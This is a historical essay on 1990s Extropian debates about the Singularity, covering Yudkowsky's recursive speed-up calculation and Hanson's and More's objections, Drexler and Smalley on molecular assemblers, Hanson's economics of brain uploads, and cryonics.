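Vinge expected "intelligence amplification", his term for using computers to make people smarter, to be much easier than building a mind from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in the human brain. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and he described the Internet as the fastest-moving intelligence amplification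 project. A reader could therefore accept his dates without believing that anyone would build a thinking machine by 2030.

Vinge's reason for expecting a sudden change also differs from Good's. Natural selection tests a new behaviour by letting animals live or die. People can try things out in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge thought that machines running such trials much faster still would open a comparable gap between themselves and people, and would then create even more intelligent minds on ever shorter timescales. He wondered what would happen a month or two after the first of them appeared, "or a day or two".

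Vinge also described what would happen if his forecast failed. A minority at the 1992 workshop suspected that single nerve cells do far more computing than most people assumed, which might leave the computers of the day ten billion times too weak. If they were right, he wrote, engineers might never automate the design of better hardware. Hardware performance would then begin to level off in the early 2000s, leaving the world with very powerful computers that never "woke up".

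In September 1998, Vinge ranked the possible outcomes by likelihood for the Extropians' mailing list, while calling it foolish to bet. He ranked a very sudden runaway growing out of many small, connected processors first. He ranked no Singularity at all second, because programmers might never learn to manage the complexity of their own software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with a gentle, gradual transition in which society and its machines come to work as one superhuman whole. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, given in the first year of the range he had forecast for the Singularity, he called it "not at all a sure thing", though still the most likely future without a catastrophe.

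### Four years to infinity

Vinge explained why progress should speed up but did not calculate by how much. Eliezer Yudkowsky calculated this in his 1996 essay "Staring into the Singularity". He assumed that computer power doubles every two years and that computers would reach human equivalence in about 2035, the same year the Extropians' FAQ gives for the Singularity. From then on, computers could do the work of the researchers who design them.

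These researchers still need two years of their own time to double the speed of computers. Once they move onto the new machines, they think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months.

| Doubling | Designers' own time | Calendar time | Total calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 2 years | 1 year | 3 years |
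| 3rd | 2 years | 6 months | 3 years 6 months |
| 4th | 2 years | 3 months | 3 years 9 months |
| 10th | 2 years | about a day and a half | 4 years, less about a day and a half |

The intervals between doublings, in years, form the series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which adds up to 4. After *t* years, computers are 4 ÷ (4 − *t*) times as fast as at the start, and at four years the denominator is zero. In a message to the Extropians' list in November 1996, Yudkowsky wrote that computer power goes to infinity four years after computers that do research reach human equivalence. If they reach it in 2035, that happens in 2039. In his essay, he called the projection pessimistic because the machines become faster but never smarter.

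The result requires machines to do all the design work, and to move onto each new generation of chips at once. It also requires chips to keep getting faster without limit. But the assumption most open to dispute is that every doubling takes the same two years of the designers' own time. Suppose instead that each doubling takes *r* times as much work as the one before. As long as *r* is less than 2, the total is still finite:

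years to infinity = 4 ÷ (2 − *r*)

If each doubling is 1.5 times as hard as the last, the wait is eight years instead of four. If it is 1.9 times as hard, the wait is forty years. At exactly 2 times, the extra work cancels the extra speed, so every doubling still takes two calendar years, and above that each doubling takes longer than the last.

Physical delays also remove the infinity. Suppose every doubling includes three months of building factories and testing chips that faster thinking cannot shorten. Then no doubling can take less than three months. Computer power would still come close to growing sixteenfold each year, so the change could still be very abrupt even though the calculation is mathematically wrong.

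Yudkowsky was replying to Robin Hanson, who had raised the first of these difficulties. Hanson had written that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer to make each improvement, and that people knew far too little to rule this out. Yudkowsky argued that a "recursive Moore's Law" could outpace the difficulty of any task, however that difficulty grew. This does not answer the objection, because making computers faster is one of the tasks that might become harder.

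Other subscribers attacked the starting assumption. Eugene Leitl denied that computer power was doubling every two years and said that memory speeds were hardly rising. He expected one more jump from machines with many processors, after which chip-making would reach its limits and further progress would have to wait for nanotechnology. He predicted the end of growth too early, since Blue Gene/L reached Moravec's estimate of the brain's power less than ten years later, although it used a great many processors.

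Two weeks after Leitl's message, Gregory Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, reminded the list of G. Harry Stine's May 1961 article "Science Fiction is Too Conservative". Stine had drawn curves through past trends and extended them upwards. On these curves, vehicles would reach near-infinite speed by 1982, and one person would control as much energy as the sun produces by 1981. Anyone born after 2000 would live for ever, barring accidents. Stine also thought that engineers might match the number of circuits in the brain by 1970. Sullivan did not want to mock him, and thought his general outline might yet prove more right than wrong. But Stine was a careful enthusiast and had still gone wrong by trusting curves that fit the past and then rose to infinity, so Yudkowsky needed a good reason to think that his own was different. Yudkowsky's curve at least had a mechanism, the feedback from faster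 designers, while Stine's curve for vehicles had none.

By September 1998, Yudkowsky had stopped defending the calculation as a scenario. He wrote that he had meant it to introduce the idea of positive feedback. He conceded that nothing justified extending the doubling time indefinitely, or assuming that artificial researchers would have exactly the abilities of human ones. He still accepted the conclusion, because he expected nanotechnology, quantum computers and cleverer designs to add to the feedback.

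Yudkowsky's own timetable was now even shorter. He thought he could produce a machine with superhuman scientific ability within five years if he had computing power equal to a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. He said he was speaking for himself and from his own knowledge, so other people had very little to check.

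### Whether each improvement makes the next one harder

Yudkowsky was writing in a debate that Hanson had organised. Hanson invited comments on Vinge's essay from about a dozen writers and scientists, and the Extropians discussed the subject on their list from 6 to 19 September 1998. Most contributors accepted that machines would probably match people within decades, but they disagreed about what would happen next.

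In his own comment, Hanson argued that self-improvement tends to get harder because people usually make the easiest improvements first. Some people, he wrote, imagine an engineer who repeatedly works to become 1% smarter and finishes a little sooner each time because of the previous improvement. If the task never gets harder, the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. Students learn how to learn, but extra years of schooling eventually add less and less because teachers begin with the most valuable ideas. Factory workers improve with practice, but ever more slowly. Average intelligence test scores rose a great deal during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate.

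His most relevant example was the computer industry. Computers had made engineers much more productive for decades, but chips had not begun to improve any faster. The engineers had become "smarter" while their design tasks had grown harder. Damien Sullivan, another subscriber, made a similar point about Yudkowsky's essay, which had credited past progress to "constant, unenhanced minds". Engineers already used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, so part of the feedback loop had been running for years. It had produced exponential growth, and Sullivan saw no reason to expect the next step to be explosive.

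This is good evidence that *r* is greater than 1, because engineers with better tools still took as long as before to achieve each doubling. It does not settle whether *r* is less than 2, which depends on how much more design work the industry was doing at the end of each doubling than at the start. Hanson asked whether anyone had figures for the number of people doing hardware research, which the central disagreement depended on, but neither he nor Yudkowsky produced any.

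The past may also be a poor guide here. When a computer helps an engineer, the engineer is still the slowest part of the process, a limit that disappears if the computer replaces the engineer. Hal Finney, who had written about electronic cash for *Extropy*, argued that computers might have had little effect on growth because the world still had too little computing power. In a few decades, he argued, machines would supply most of the world's combined brain and computer power. If they could use their computing power about as well as people use their brains, and if that power then grew to thousands or millions of times humanity's brainpower, the ability to solve problems might grow by a similar factor.

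Hanson replied that even this would make the world economy double perhaps every two years. That would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards, but he was not sure it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. He also questioned whether faster thinking leads to faster growth. Over the last hundred thousand years, growth had sped up enormously while brains ran at the same speed, and in the twentieth century computers had become vastly faster without much change in growth. He argued that faster thinking makes some kinds of production cheaper, which raises output once but does not necessarily raise its growth rate afterward.

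Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how intelligence improves. Yudkowsky expected a few big discoveries, each making the next one easier. Hanson thought that progress in artificial intelligence came from many small insights, which researchers reach only after years of reading and experience. When John Clark asked what would happen if machines found those insights astronomically faster, Hanson replied that somebody first had to show why the rate would rise that much.

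Yudkowsky's own comment had been limited to 1,500 words. He expanded on it in *Singularity Analysis*, which began as a response to the other comments. He built his case on a "seed AI", a program designed to improve its own code. An improvement can free computing power for further improvements and make the program better at finding them. Progress takes off if each step helps the next enough, and otherwise fades out. This approach is more useful than the four-year sum because it allows for a program that stalls. But the answer depends on how a particular program would behave, and Yudkowsky had not built it.

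The debate ended without agreement about its subject. Vinge reduced his position to the claim that superhuman intelligence was plausible within a few years of further progress, and that the resulting advances would be harder to understand than earlier ones. Hanson had hoped to examine a definite argument for sudden change. He cried "Uncle" and complained that Vinge would not defend his dramatic opinions on timing. Yudkowsky wrote a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which each person sees the Singularity in terms of their own profession. The mathematician sees models break down, the economist sees one more revolution at a manageable pace, and Yudkowsky, as a "cognitive engineer", sees intelligence overturning everything.

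Nick Bostrom separated three claims that people run together under the name "Singularity": that change will be extremely fast, that superintelligence will appear, and that nobody can predict what follows. He doubted the third even if the other two were true. He argued that human beings would create the first superintelligence and presumably choose its values, which should reveal a good deal about what it would do. He added that if nothing were predictable, nobody would have any reason to try to make the Singularity turn out well.

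Hanson kept his position in a later debate with Yudkowsky. In *Fund UberTool?*, part of that debate, he considered companies whose tools help improve other tools, which in turn help improve the first ones. Tools in such a cycle can improve together very quickly, but he argued that these bursts usually end soon, and he counted no more than three great ones in human history. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, similarly argues that the leading philosophical defences of a rapid intelligence explosion rest on growth assumptions that have too little support.

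### More's surge

Max More's 1998 comment is perhaps the most surprising, since he had founded the movement in which the Singularity became popular. He noticed that most people who heard Vinge's argument doubted that machines would ever reach human level, but accepted the jump from there to superintelligence without much trouble. More himself had no doubt that machines would reach human level at some point, but he questioned almost everything that was supposed to happen afterwards.

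A machine of human ability could certainly think faster on faster hardware. Vinge had called this "weak superhumanity" and had admitted its limits, asking whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to a human insight. More applied the same reasoning to people, arguing that a very fast human mind would still have a limited imagination and lose its way in long chains of reasoning. It would also have to run experiments and wait for the results. Alexander Chislenko, another of Hanson's contributors, similarly wrote that if programmers can model a small insect today, a million times more memory and speed will give them a lot of very fast insects.

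More asked why machines of human ability should succeed at improving intelligence when people had not. A single machine might think faster than a single researcher, but a community of researchers can divide up the work. He thought extra speed would make no major difference without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence. Enormous improvements might take "years or decades or even centuries". Both he and Yudkowsky were leading Extropians who expected human-level machines, but that same month Yudkowsky was allowing between an hour and a year for such improvements.

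More's comparison with human researchers leaves out the fact that a program can be edited and copied. People cannot easily inspect or alter their own brains, and raising and training another scientist takes about twenty years. More allowed that millions of very fast minds working together would bring "impressively swift improvements", but he first considered the case of one superintelligence or a few. If hardware is as cheap as the forecasts in the FAQ suppose, whoever has one such mind can soon run many copies of it.

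More's economic argument is harder to answer. A superintelligence that wanted to change the world would need money, equipment and the cooperation of people and companies, most of which would go on working at their usual pace. Unless advanced robots and nanotechnology already existed, physical changes would take time. As evidence, More noted that businesses had used computers for decades, but clear gains in productivity had begun to appear only in the previous few years, as companies reorganised their work around the machines. He concluded, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity", though he acknowledged that he could be wrong.

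The surge is compatible with an early date for machine intelligence. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (2002), More discussed the subject with Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of exponential progress. More traced his interest in it to a dissatisfaction with the limits of human wisdom, emotion and perception that predated his study of accelerating technology. Kurzweil's curves forecast what computers will be able to do, while More's objection concerns how long society will then take to change, so they could both be right.

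In June 2025 More returned to the argument in his online newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, with "Putting Brakes on the Singularity", which discussed the economic, organisational and psychological obstacles that slow a new technology. "The Non-Singular Singularity" followed in August. It distinguished accelerating change from an intelligence explosion and from a horizon beyond which nobody can predict, and asked whether people could keep accelerating change and avoid the other two.

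A reader of the August essay doubted that change was accelerating, writing that American productivity had grown by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79% between 1985 and 2020. In what appears to be his reply, More agreed that there was no trend towards faster economic growth and that artificial intelligence had so far shown no sign of changing this. He added that many people who believe in the Singularity expect a sudden break in the trend. Good's explosion begins only when machines take over the design work, so slow growth is weaker evidence against his argument than against the claim that a smooth acceleration is already under way.

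Max More has grown more cautious over time. In *A conversation with Max More*, Giulio Prisco reports that More doubts that large language models, the text-trained programs behind today's chatbots, will lead to superintelligence, and that he expects regulation and culture to slow the spread of new technology. Prisco, who met More through the Extropians' list in the late 1990s, used to find the list's timelines unrealistically optimistic, but recent progress in artificial intelligence has made him much more hopeful about all the technologies the Extropians discussed.

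## Nanotechnology and brain copying as rival first breakthroughs

Max More assumed a world without advanced nanotechnology when he forecast a slow surge, but some people in and around the movement expected nanotechnology or uploading to come before superintelligence. Eric Drexler thought that machines that could build with single atoms would arrive within fifty years and perhaps within ten. Robin Hanson thought people might copy brains into computers before anyone could write an intelligent program from scratch. Either breakthrough could change the world enormously before anyone designed a machine as intelligent as a person.

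### How assemblers would work

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler starts from living cells, which already contain molecule-sized machines. The ribosome joins amino acids into a protein in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. Proteins fold into shapes that can do mechanical work. Some bacteria, for example, swim with a reversible protein motor that turns a corkscrew-shaped propeller. Drexler took this as proof that small clusters of atoms can act as programmable machines and build other such machines.

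Engineers would begin by designing new proteins. By 1986 they could already make DNA to order and have bacteria produce the protein it specified, but they could not yet choose a chain of amino acids that would fold into a shape they wanted. Drexler thought this problem was easier than it looked. Biologists were trying to predict how natural proteins fold, and those proteins had not evolved to be predictable. Engineers could limit themselves to chains that fold predictably.

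The new proteins would then be tools for working with tougher materials. Chemists usually mix molecules in a liquid and let them collide, so they can rarely target one particular hydrogen atom among a hundred on the surface of a large molecule. A protein machine could hold the large molecule and press a small reactive one against exactly the right spot, where the two would bond. By repeating this, it could build a solid object of metal, ceramic or diamond.

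Some of those objects would be better machines for the same job, able to work in acid, in a vacuum or at temperatures that destroy protein. Drexler called these machines assemblers. He claimed they could put atoms into almost any reasonable arrangement, and so build almost anything the laws of nature allow, including more assemblers.

Drexler again pointed to cells to answer several objections from physics and biology. He argued that heat vibrations do not stop molecular machines from working accurately, since the machinery that copies DNA in some cells makes less than one error in 100 billion operations. But a gram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so an assembler with that error rate could still misplace half a trillion of them, and large products would have to work despite many faults. Drexler also argued that evolution had never produced an assembler because it proceeds by small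 changes, and a living thing cannot shut down while it replaces its DNA and proteins with something better.

These answers show that molecular machines are possible, but every example comes from biochemistry. As Drexler himself pointed out, no cell makes diamond, so the existence of cells does not show that a machine could make it.

Drexler wrote that these developments would sweep the world "within ten to fifty years", or between 1996 and 2036. He based this on incentives rather than a doubling curve. He expected every step towards assemblers to bring an immediate reward, such as a new enzyme or a stronger fibre for aircraft, so companies and armed forces would keep paying for the next one. Some biochemists were also optimistic. William Rastetter of the biotechnology company Genentech said that the design of enzymes from scratch might be less than ten or fifteen years off. Competition gives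 people a good reason to keep going, but it is little help in estimating how many steps there are, and Drexler's upper limit of fifty years allows for many.

### The loop between nanotechnology and artificial intelligence

Drexler expected better design software to speed up work on molecular tools. He quoted the biologist Frederick Blattner, who had noticed that chess programs had reached a level just below grandmaster and wondered whether the protein-folding problem was also closer to a solution than people thought.

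Assemblers would in turn make computers far more powerful. Chip makers in 1986 built flat circuits with unavoidable flaws, whereas assemblers could build in three dimensions with every atom in place. Even a mechanical computer would be fast at that scale. By Drexler's figures, mechanical signals move about 100,000 times slower than electronic ones, but they would travel only a millionth as far, so the delay would be a tenth as long. Such a computer, with a billion bytes of storage, would fit into a box the size of a bacterium. He thought electronic versions would probably run thousands of times faster than the microcomputers of the day. In his foreword to Drexler's book, Marvin Minsky imagined people assembling trillions of these tiny processors into intelligent machines.

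Drexler thought a machine could take part in this loop without passing as a person. He separated "technical AI", which deals with the physical world and can do engineering, from "social AI", which deals with human minds and might pass a Turing test. A program that designs molecules has to model atoms and forces, but it doesn't have to hold a conversation. Kurzweil's 1990 prediction was about the Turing test. If Drexler was right, software might transform technology years before it passed that test.

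The loop also makes it harder to say which technology comes first. In a talk published by his company, Self-Aware Systems (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro said he thought that whichever of nanotechnology and artificial intelligence arrived first would probably lead quickly to the other, because nanotechnology would provide machines fast enough to produce artificial intelligence by brute force. Hanson and Duch had doubted that step when they replied to Moravec.

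### Ten years, or twenty, or twenty-five

David Krieger wrote the answer on nanotechnology in the Extropians' FAQ. Hibbert and colleagues print his estimate that the new abilities could be available in "as little as ten years" if no world war or economic upheaval intervened. His personal guess was 20 or 25 years. The answer is undated, but it cites Drexler's 1992 book *Nanosystems*. If Krieger wrote it between then and 1998, his guess falls between 2012 and 2023, well before the FAQ's date of 2035 for the Singularity.

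Krieger also repeated a warning from Tim May, another Extropian, that money might be the main obstacle. Each intermediate technology needed profitable uses, which the FAQ calls "oases of profitability", to pay for the next. Drexler had assumed that these would turn up at every step, but May thought people still had to find them.

Of the people who expected nanotechnology to cause the Singularity, the FAQ names only Drexler, who was "reportedly" predicting it for much sooner than 2035. Nanotechnology could bring about the FAQ's kind of Singularity, a peak in technical progress, mainly because its machines could copy themselves. In an article that Hal Finney excerpted for the Extropians' list in August 2001, the chemist Richard Smalley described an imaginary assembler that places up to a billion atoms a second. Working alone, it would take about 1.6 million years to make a gram of diamond.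 But if the assembler and each of its copies could make a new copy every hour, then after 34 doublings, or about a day and a half, there would be enough assemblers to make that gram in an hour.

This is explosive growth without any increase in intelligence. It can't continue for long, because the assemblers need raw materials, energy and somewhere to release their heat. Still, people who owned such machines could become extremely rich. According to the FAQ, even a machine that made 99% of its own parts would have dramatic economic effects.

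### Smalley's objections

Smalley, who worked at Rice University and had won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought none of this would happen. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (Scientific American, 2001), he asked how soon Drexler's tiny robots would appear and replied, "The simple answer is never."

Smalley gave two reasons. The first was the "fat fingers" problem. An atom's bonds depend on all the atoms around it, so a robot that inserts one atom must also control its neighbours, with a separate arm for each. The arms are themselves made of atoms and would not all fit into a space a nanometre across. The second was the "sticky fingers" problem. The atoms of the fingers would stick to the atom they were carrying, so the robot often could not release it in the right place. Finney, who passed on the excerpts, remarked that readers who knew Smalley's earlier criticisms would find little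 new in them.

Drexler replied in an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced that letter and the three that followed it. Drexler complained that he had never proposed such fingers. He said his machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded together and so need no separate handling. He argued that assemblers would work without fingers, as enzymes and ribosomes do.

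Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but used it against Drexler. Enzymes work in water, so they cannot make anything that water would destroy. Living things build a wide variety of structures, but never a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper or aluminium. If Drexler's machine worked in water, it could make little beyond the materials of biology. If it worked without water, it needed a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries, and Smalley asked him to describe it.

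Drexler answered that he had in mind something more like a factory, with conveyors, computers and positioning devices but no enzymes. He called its chemistry "machine-phase". A positioning device would bring two molecules together at a chosen place and angle and keep other molecules away, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. He expected such a device to carry out about a million steps a second, with reliability close to that of computer switching. Shrinking moving parts a millionfold also lets them cycle a million times as often, so a factory made from them produces a million times as much for its weight.

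Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together will usually produce a reaction, but seldom the one you want. The atoms have to follow a particular path through many intermediate positions, and in his view only something very like an enzyme could guide them along it. He suspected that Drexler could force only "a very, very short list" of reactions by positioning alone.

By the end, Drexler and Smalley were no longer arguing about fingers. Drexler won that part of the argument because his designs contained none, but Smalley's later objection is much stronger. In 1986 Drexler had promised almost any reasonable arrangement of atoms. In 2003 he conceded that when a reaction gives the wrong product, the engineer must change the conditions or choose a different thing to make. The number of reactions that work therefore determines whether the result is something close to the assembler of 1986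 or a specialised tool for chemists. Drexler had calculations and Smalley had a chemist's experience, but neither had a machine to test.

They also disagreed about what the public should hear. Smalley had read school essays by children who were frightened of self-copying robots, and he told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He worried that nanotechnology would lose public support because of such fears. Drexler thought the dangers were a reason for the United States and its allies to do the research first. By then he had moved away from the idea of self-copying robots. According to Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, he and others had concluded that swarms of microscopic, self-copying assemblers were far from the most efficient way to manufacture things.

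The US National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of its review of federal nanotechnology research, describes experiments in which scientists removed chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface and put single phosphorus atoms into the crystal. The review's expert committee saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning matter at that scale. It estimated that if the smallest features on mass-produced chips kept halving in size every five years, mass production would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years, or around 2046.

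That forecast is for patterns on chips, though, and a machine that builds large objects from atoms would be much harder to make. It would have to run very fast, with very few errors and hardly any wasted energy. The committee noted that theorists had argued this was possible. But Foresight Institute's *National academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* quotes its conclusion that experiments to back up such predictions did not appear to exist. Smalley, who said "never", and Drexler, who was confident that assemblers were "definitely" feasible, therefore both went further than the evidence.

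### Copying a mind without understanding it

Hanson (1994) described a different route to a sudden change in *If Uploads Come First*, published in *Extropy*. Nine years of artificial intelligence research had left him with the impression that designing a mind from scratch might be among the hardest tasks people ever face. If so, computers as powerful as the brain could exist for a long time before anyone knew how to program them to think.

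Uploading might get around this problem. Programmers often port software, or move it to a new type of computer, without understanding how it works. They only need to understand the language it is written in. Hanson thought people could port a brain in the same way. They would need a good model of each small unit, such as a nerve cell or a synapse, but would not have to explain how a brain produces a thought.

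Copying a brain requires powerful computers, good models of the brain's units and a way to record the whole brain. Ralph Merkle had made the technical case that such a recording was possible. His *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989), written at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, predicted that a complete map of the connections in a human brain was "only a few decades away".

The basic method already existed. Researchers cut brain tissue into very thin slices, photographed each slice with an electron microscope and traced the outlines of the cells from slice to slice. They then stacked the outlines in a computer to make a three-dimensional model. They had reconstructed a whole nematode worm this way, including the 338 cells of its nervous system. But people had to trace the cells by eye, and nobody had yet fully automated the tracing for nerve tissue.

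Merkle thought that cheaper computers and better image analysis would remove this bottleneck. He also suggested developing brain tissue stains for computers. Scientists had chosen stains that show plenty of detail to the human eye, but a program does better with a simple picture in which only the cell boundaries stand out. One laboratory had produced such a stain by accident, on zebrafish brain tissue, but could not reproduce it.

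A working model of a brain requires both a map of the connections and knowledge of what each connection does. Merkle had some encouraging evidence that a synapse's appearance reflects its function. Synapses in the cortex come in two types that look different under the microscope, and in every case studied so far one type excited the next cell while the other inhibited it. Synapses in trained sea snails also looked different from the same synapses in untrained ones. He expected stains for particular molecules to reveal much of the rest, but said the subject needed a paper of its own.

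"A few decades" was a bold forecast. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, roughly 300 million times as many as the worm has. Closing that gap takes about 28 doublings. If the size of the largest possible reconstruction doubled every year from 1989, a human brain could be reconstructed in about 2017. If it doubled every two years, that would happen in about 2045. Both estimates are generous to Merkle, because they ignore the greater number of connections on each human neuron.

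Merkle thought such maps could also help people design artificial intelligence, which is a problem for Hanson's scenario. He quoted Minsky's remark that artificial intelligence might take 500 years or be just around the corner. Evolution had needed something like 100 million years to produce intelligence, so researchers who worked 100,000 times faster would still need a thousand. Merkle therefore thought that studying natural brains might be quicker than rediscovering the principles of intelligence from scratch, and that what people learned could come to dominate the design of artificial systems. Hanson's scenario requires scientists to understand the brain's units while its overall organisation stays obscure. If they begin to understand the organisation as they map it, somebody may build a simpler artificial mind before the first upload is ready.

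### What happens to wages

Hanson thought the results of uploading were easier to foresee than those of nanotechnology, because uploads would still be people. They would have ordinary human motives, so ordinary economics would apply to them. The big difference is that they could copy themselves, and each copy would be ready to work immediately.

Hanson asks the reader to imagine an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to lend her the price of a computer brain and a body for a copy. If the copy can earn enough to repay the loan and still have a life worth living, she may well agree. The same reasoning applies to the next copy, and the one after that. Each new lawyer adds to the competition, so pay falls until another copy would no longer be worthwhile:

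lowest wage = yearly cost of the hardware + running costs + the least a copy will live on

Hanson gives no figures for this, so the ones here are invented. Contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year. The hardware for one upload costs $200,000, and interest and wear come to 20% of its price each year. Power, upkeep and a minimum standard of living cost another $10,000 a year. The price of hardware halves every two years.

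| Years after the first upload | Price of hardware | Yearly hardware cost | Other costs | Lowest wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 | $100,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| 4 | $50,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 6 | $25,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| 10 | $6,250 | $1,250 | $10,000 | $11,250 |

At first, a copy earns $50,000 a year more than it costs, which gives lenders and lawyers willing to be copied a financial incentive to make more. After ten years, the cost of hardware has little effect on wages, which depend almost entirely on how much a copy is willing to live on.

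That amount would fall below $10,000. If one equally good lawyer would accept $6,000, her copies could undercut all the others, and most contract lawyers would soon be copies of her. Investors would look for such people because their copies would be the most likely to repay a loan. Hanson saw this as a rapid return of Darwinian evolution to human affairs. It would favour people who value life even when it is hard or short, and who do not much mind if a copy runs out of money and loses its body, provided another copy survives.

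Some things would slow the fall in wages. Workers need time to learn a job, mostly from the people around them. Early uploads would have clumsy bodies, so Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers. A family of copies might also agree to limit its numbers to keep its wages up, much as a software company charges more for a program than it costs to make another copy.

Hanson thought total wealth would grow even as wages fell, and that anyone who owned a share of it could live on the returns. Ownership would therefore matter a great deal. In the invented example, a human lawyer earns $100,000 from work and $20,000 from shares. After four years, work pays only $20,000, so the income from shares has to grow fivefold to keep the lawyer's total the same. A colleague with no shares loses four-fifths of their income. Hanson proposed taxing uploads and compensating the losers,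 but admitted that political systems have often failed to make such deals.

He also argued that poverty would be no misfortune for the copies, since they would have preferred many poor copies to a single rich one, as parents prefer children to a life of leisure. This is hard to accept entirely. By his own account, lenders would choose people with the most extreme and pliable values, and a preference that lenders select because it is profitable is weaker evidence of a good life than one people came to on their own. His account also allows that an upload who lost a copy to thieves might end up with millions of copies tortured into slavery.

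Some of Hanson's most vivid details require nanotechnology as well as brain copying. He assumed that a brain model takes 10¹⁵ instructions a second, ten times Moravec's estimate, and that its computer uses Drexler's molecular parts. An upload could then live in a body about 7 millimetres tall that moved and thought 260 times faster than a person and gave off 16 watts, glowing in the air like Tinkerbell. Billions of these people could live in one high-rise. The argument about wages does not depend on these details, only on a copy costing less than it earns.

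### Where to put the effort

If assemblers came first, the urgent work was in chemistry and protein engineering, and in preparing for the consequences. Drexler thought that waiting to see what happened could lead to many millions of deaths and might even end life on Earth. He believed that only worldwide destruction or worldwide controls could stop the race, so he wanted people to understand the technology before it arrived. Work on machine intelligence could wait, or contribute design software in the meantime. Repairing the cells of frozen patients would also depend on assemblers.

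Hanson wanted to speed up research on uploading because he thought delay would make the change more violent. Computers would keep getting cheaper while politicians held uploading back. In the example above, if a country allows uploading at once, lawyers' pay drops from $100,000 to $50,000 and then declines over several years. If the country waits ten years, their pay drops to $11,250 almost immediately. The earliest uploads would also have a bigger lead, because cheap hardware would let them run fast and fill most jobs with their copies.

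He did not think the same was true of nanotechnology. If assemblers came late, ordinary manufacturing would have had time to improve, and the jump would be smaller. The exception was "design-ahead", in which engineers design products for assemblers that do not exist yet. A large stock of designs would make the change more sudden when the first assembler worked.

Uploading also called for legal and financial preparation. Hanson wanted laws that let uploads borrow, and markets where people could sell a fraction of their future wages and buy shares with the money. He warned against treating uploads as property, and against banishing them to space, because groups that live apart are more likely to fight. His forecast gave readers more reason to invest in a mutual fund than to learn chemistry, which would have been useful preparation for Drexler's nanotechnology.

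People who put machine intelligence first later argued that, for safety, it had to come before nanotechnology. Hanson's article is less useful to them, because he expected human-level artificial intelligence to end the age of uploads and did not try to forecast what would follow. In a footnote, though, he added that people should prepare in exactly the same way in case artificial intelligence arrived first, by making sure they did not depend on their wages.

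## Cryonics as protection against a long wait

Drexler's readers had to judge whether nanotechnology was close enough to prepare for, and Hanson's had to judge whether uploads would come before intelligent programs. Someone who signed up for cryonics could leave both questions open. It would be better if machines able to repair a frozen brain arrived in 2030 than in 2300, but the patient would not notice the delay. The Lifeboat Foundation ties revival to molecular nanotechnology but does not need a date for it, since a patient can stay frozen "for as long as it takes" if someone keeps replenishing the liquid nitrogen.

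Cold makes such a wait chemically possible. Song and Dever's *Brain Freeze* gives the rule of thumb that reactions run half as fast for every 10 °C of cooling. Cooling with liquid nitrogen halves their speed 22 times, so decay that would normally take one second takes 48 days. By the same rule, 150 years of storage does about as much chemical damage as 19 minutes at ordinary temperatures. Background radiation still does damage in the cold, but Merkle estimates in *Will Cryonics Work?* that a patient would take about 6,000 years to absorb a dose that is lethal today.

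### Ettinger's case

*The Prospect of Immortality* opens with the claim that "most of us now living have a chance for personal, physical immortality". Its argument, which bheater quotes in *Would you like to be alive in the year 5000 AD?*, combines a fact with an assumption. The fact is that a low enough temperature preserves a dead body indefinitely. The assumption is that, if civilisation lasts, medicine should eventually be able to repair nearly anything, including damage from freezing, old age and whatever killed the patient.

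In 1949 the English biologist Christopher Polge froze sperm and thawed them alive, and Ettinger expected that doing the same for organs and whole bodies would be largely a matter of scale. It was much harder. Song and Dever explain that a litre of blood mostly survives freezing because its cells are separate, but in a kidney, ice tears the connections between the cells, and the thawed organ fails even though most of the cells are intact.

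Damage from freezing doesn't defeat Ettinger's argument, because he assumes that future medicine will be able to repair it. But the argument then depends almost entirely on that assumption, which has no date. The dust jacket of the 1965 British edition of Ettinger's *The Prospect of Immortality* allows fifty, a hundred or a thousand years, since "time becomes meaningless in this context". Nobody can refute a forecast like that by waiting. Ettinger also made a forecast that people could check when he suggested that freezing might become standard care for the dying within about five years. *An Exploratory Survey Examining the Familiarity with and Attitudes Toward Cryonic Preservation* (Badger, 1998) reports that cryonics firms had frozen only about 100 people by 1998.

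Ettinger also expected machines to think. VICE quotes him describing a second industrial revolution, "now barely beginning", in which machines replace human brains as they had replaced muscles in the first. He wrote that computers could already solve difficult problems and that it seemed "only a matter of time until they can 'really think'". He wrote this in 1964, a year before Good published his paper on the ultraintelligent machine.

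Good wanted a machine that would invent things, while Ettinger mainly wanted one that would keep working. He imagined "huge surgeon-machines, working 24 hours a day for decades or even centuries", which would restore frozen brains cell by cell. A patient might therefore wait a long time even after the technology existed. Ettinger expected doctors to improve revived patients as well as cure them, so that the patients could take part in a grander world than the one they had left.

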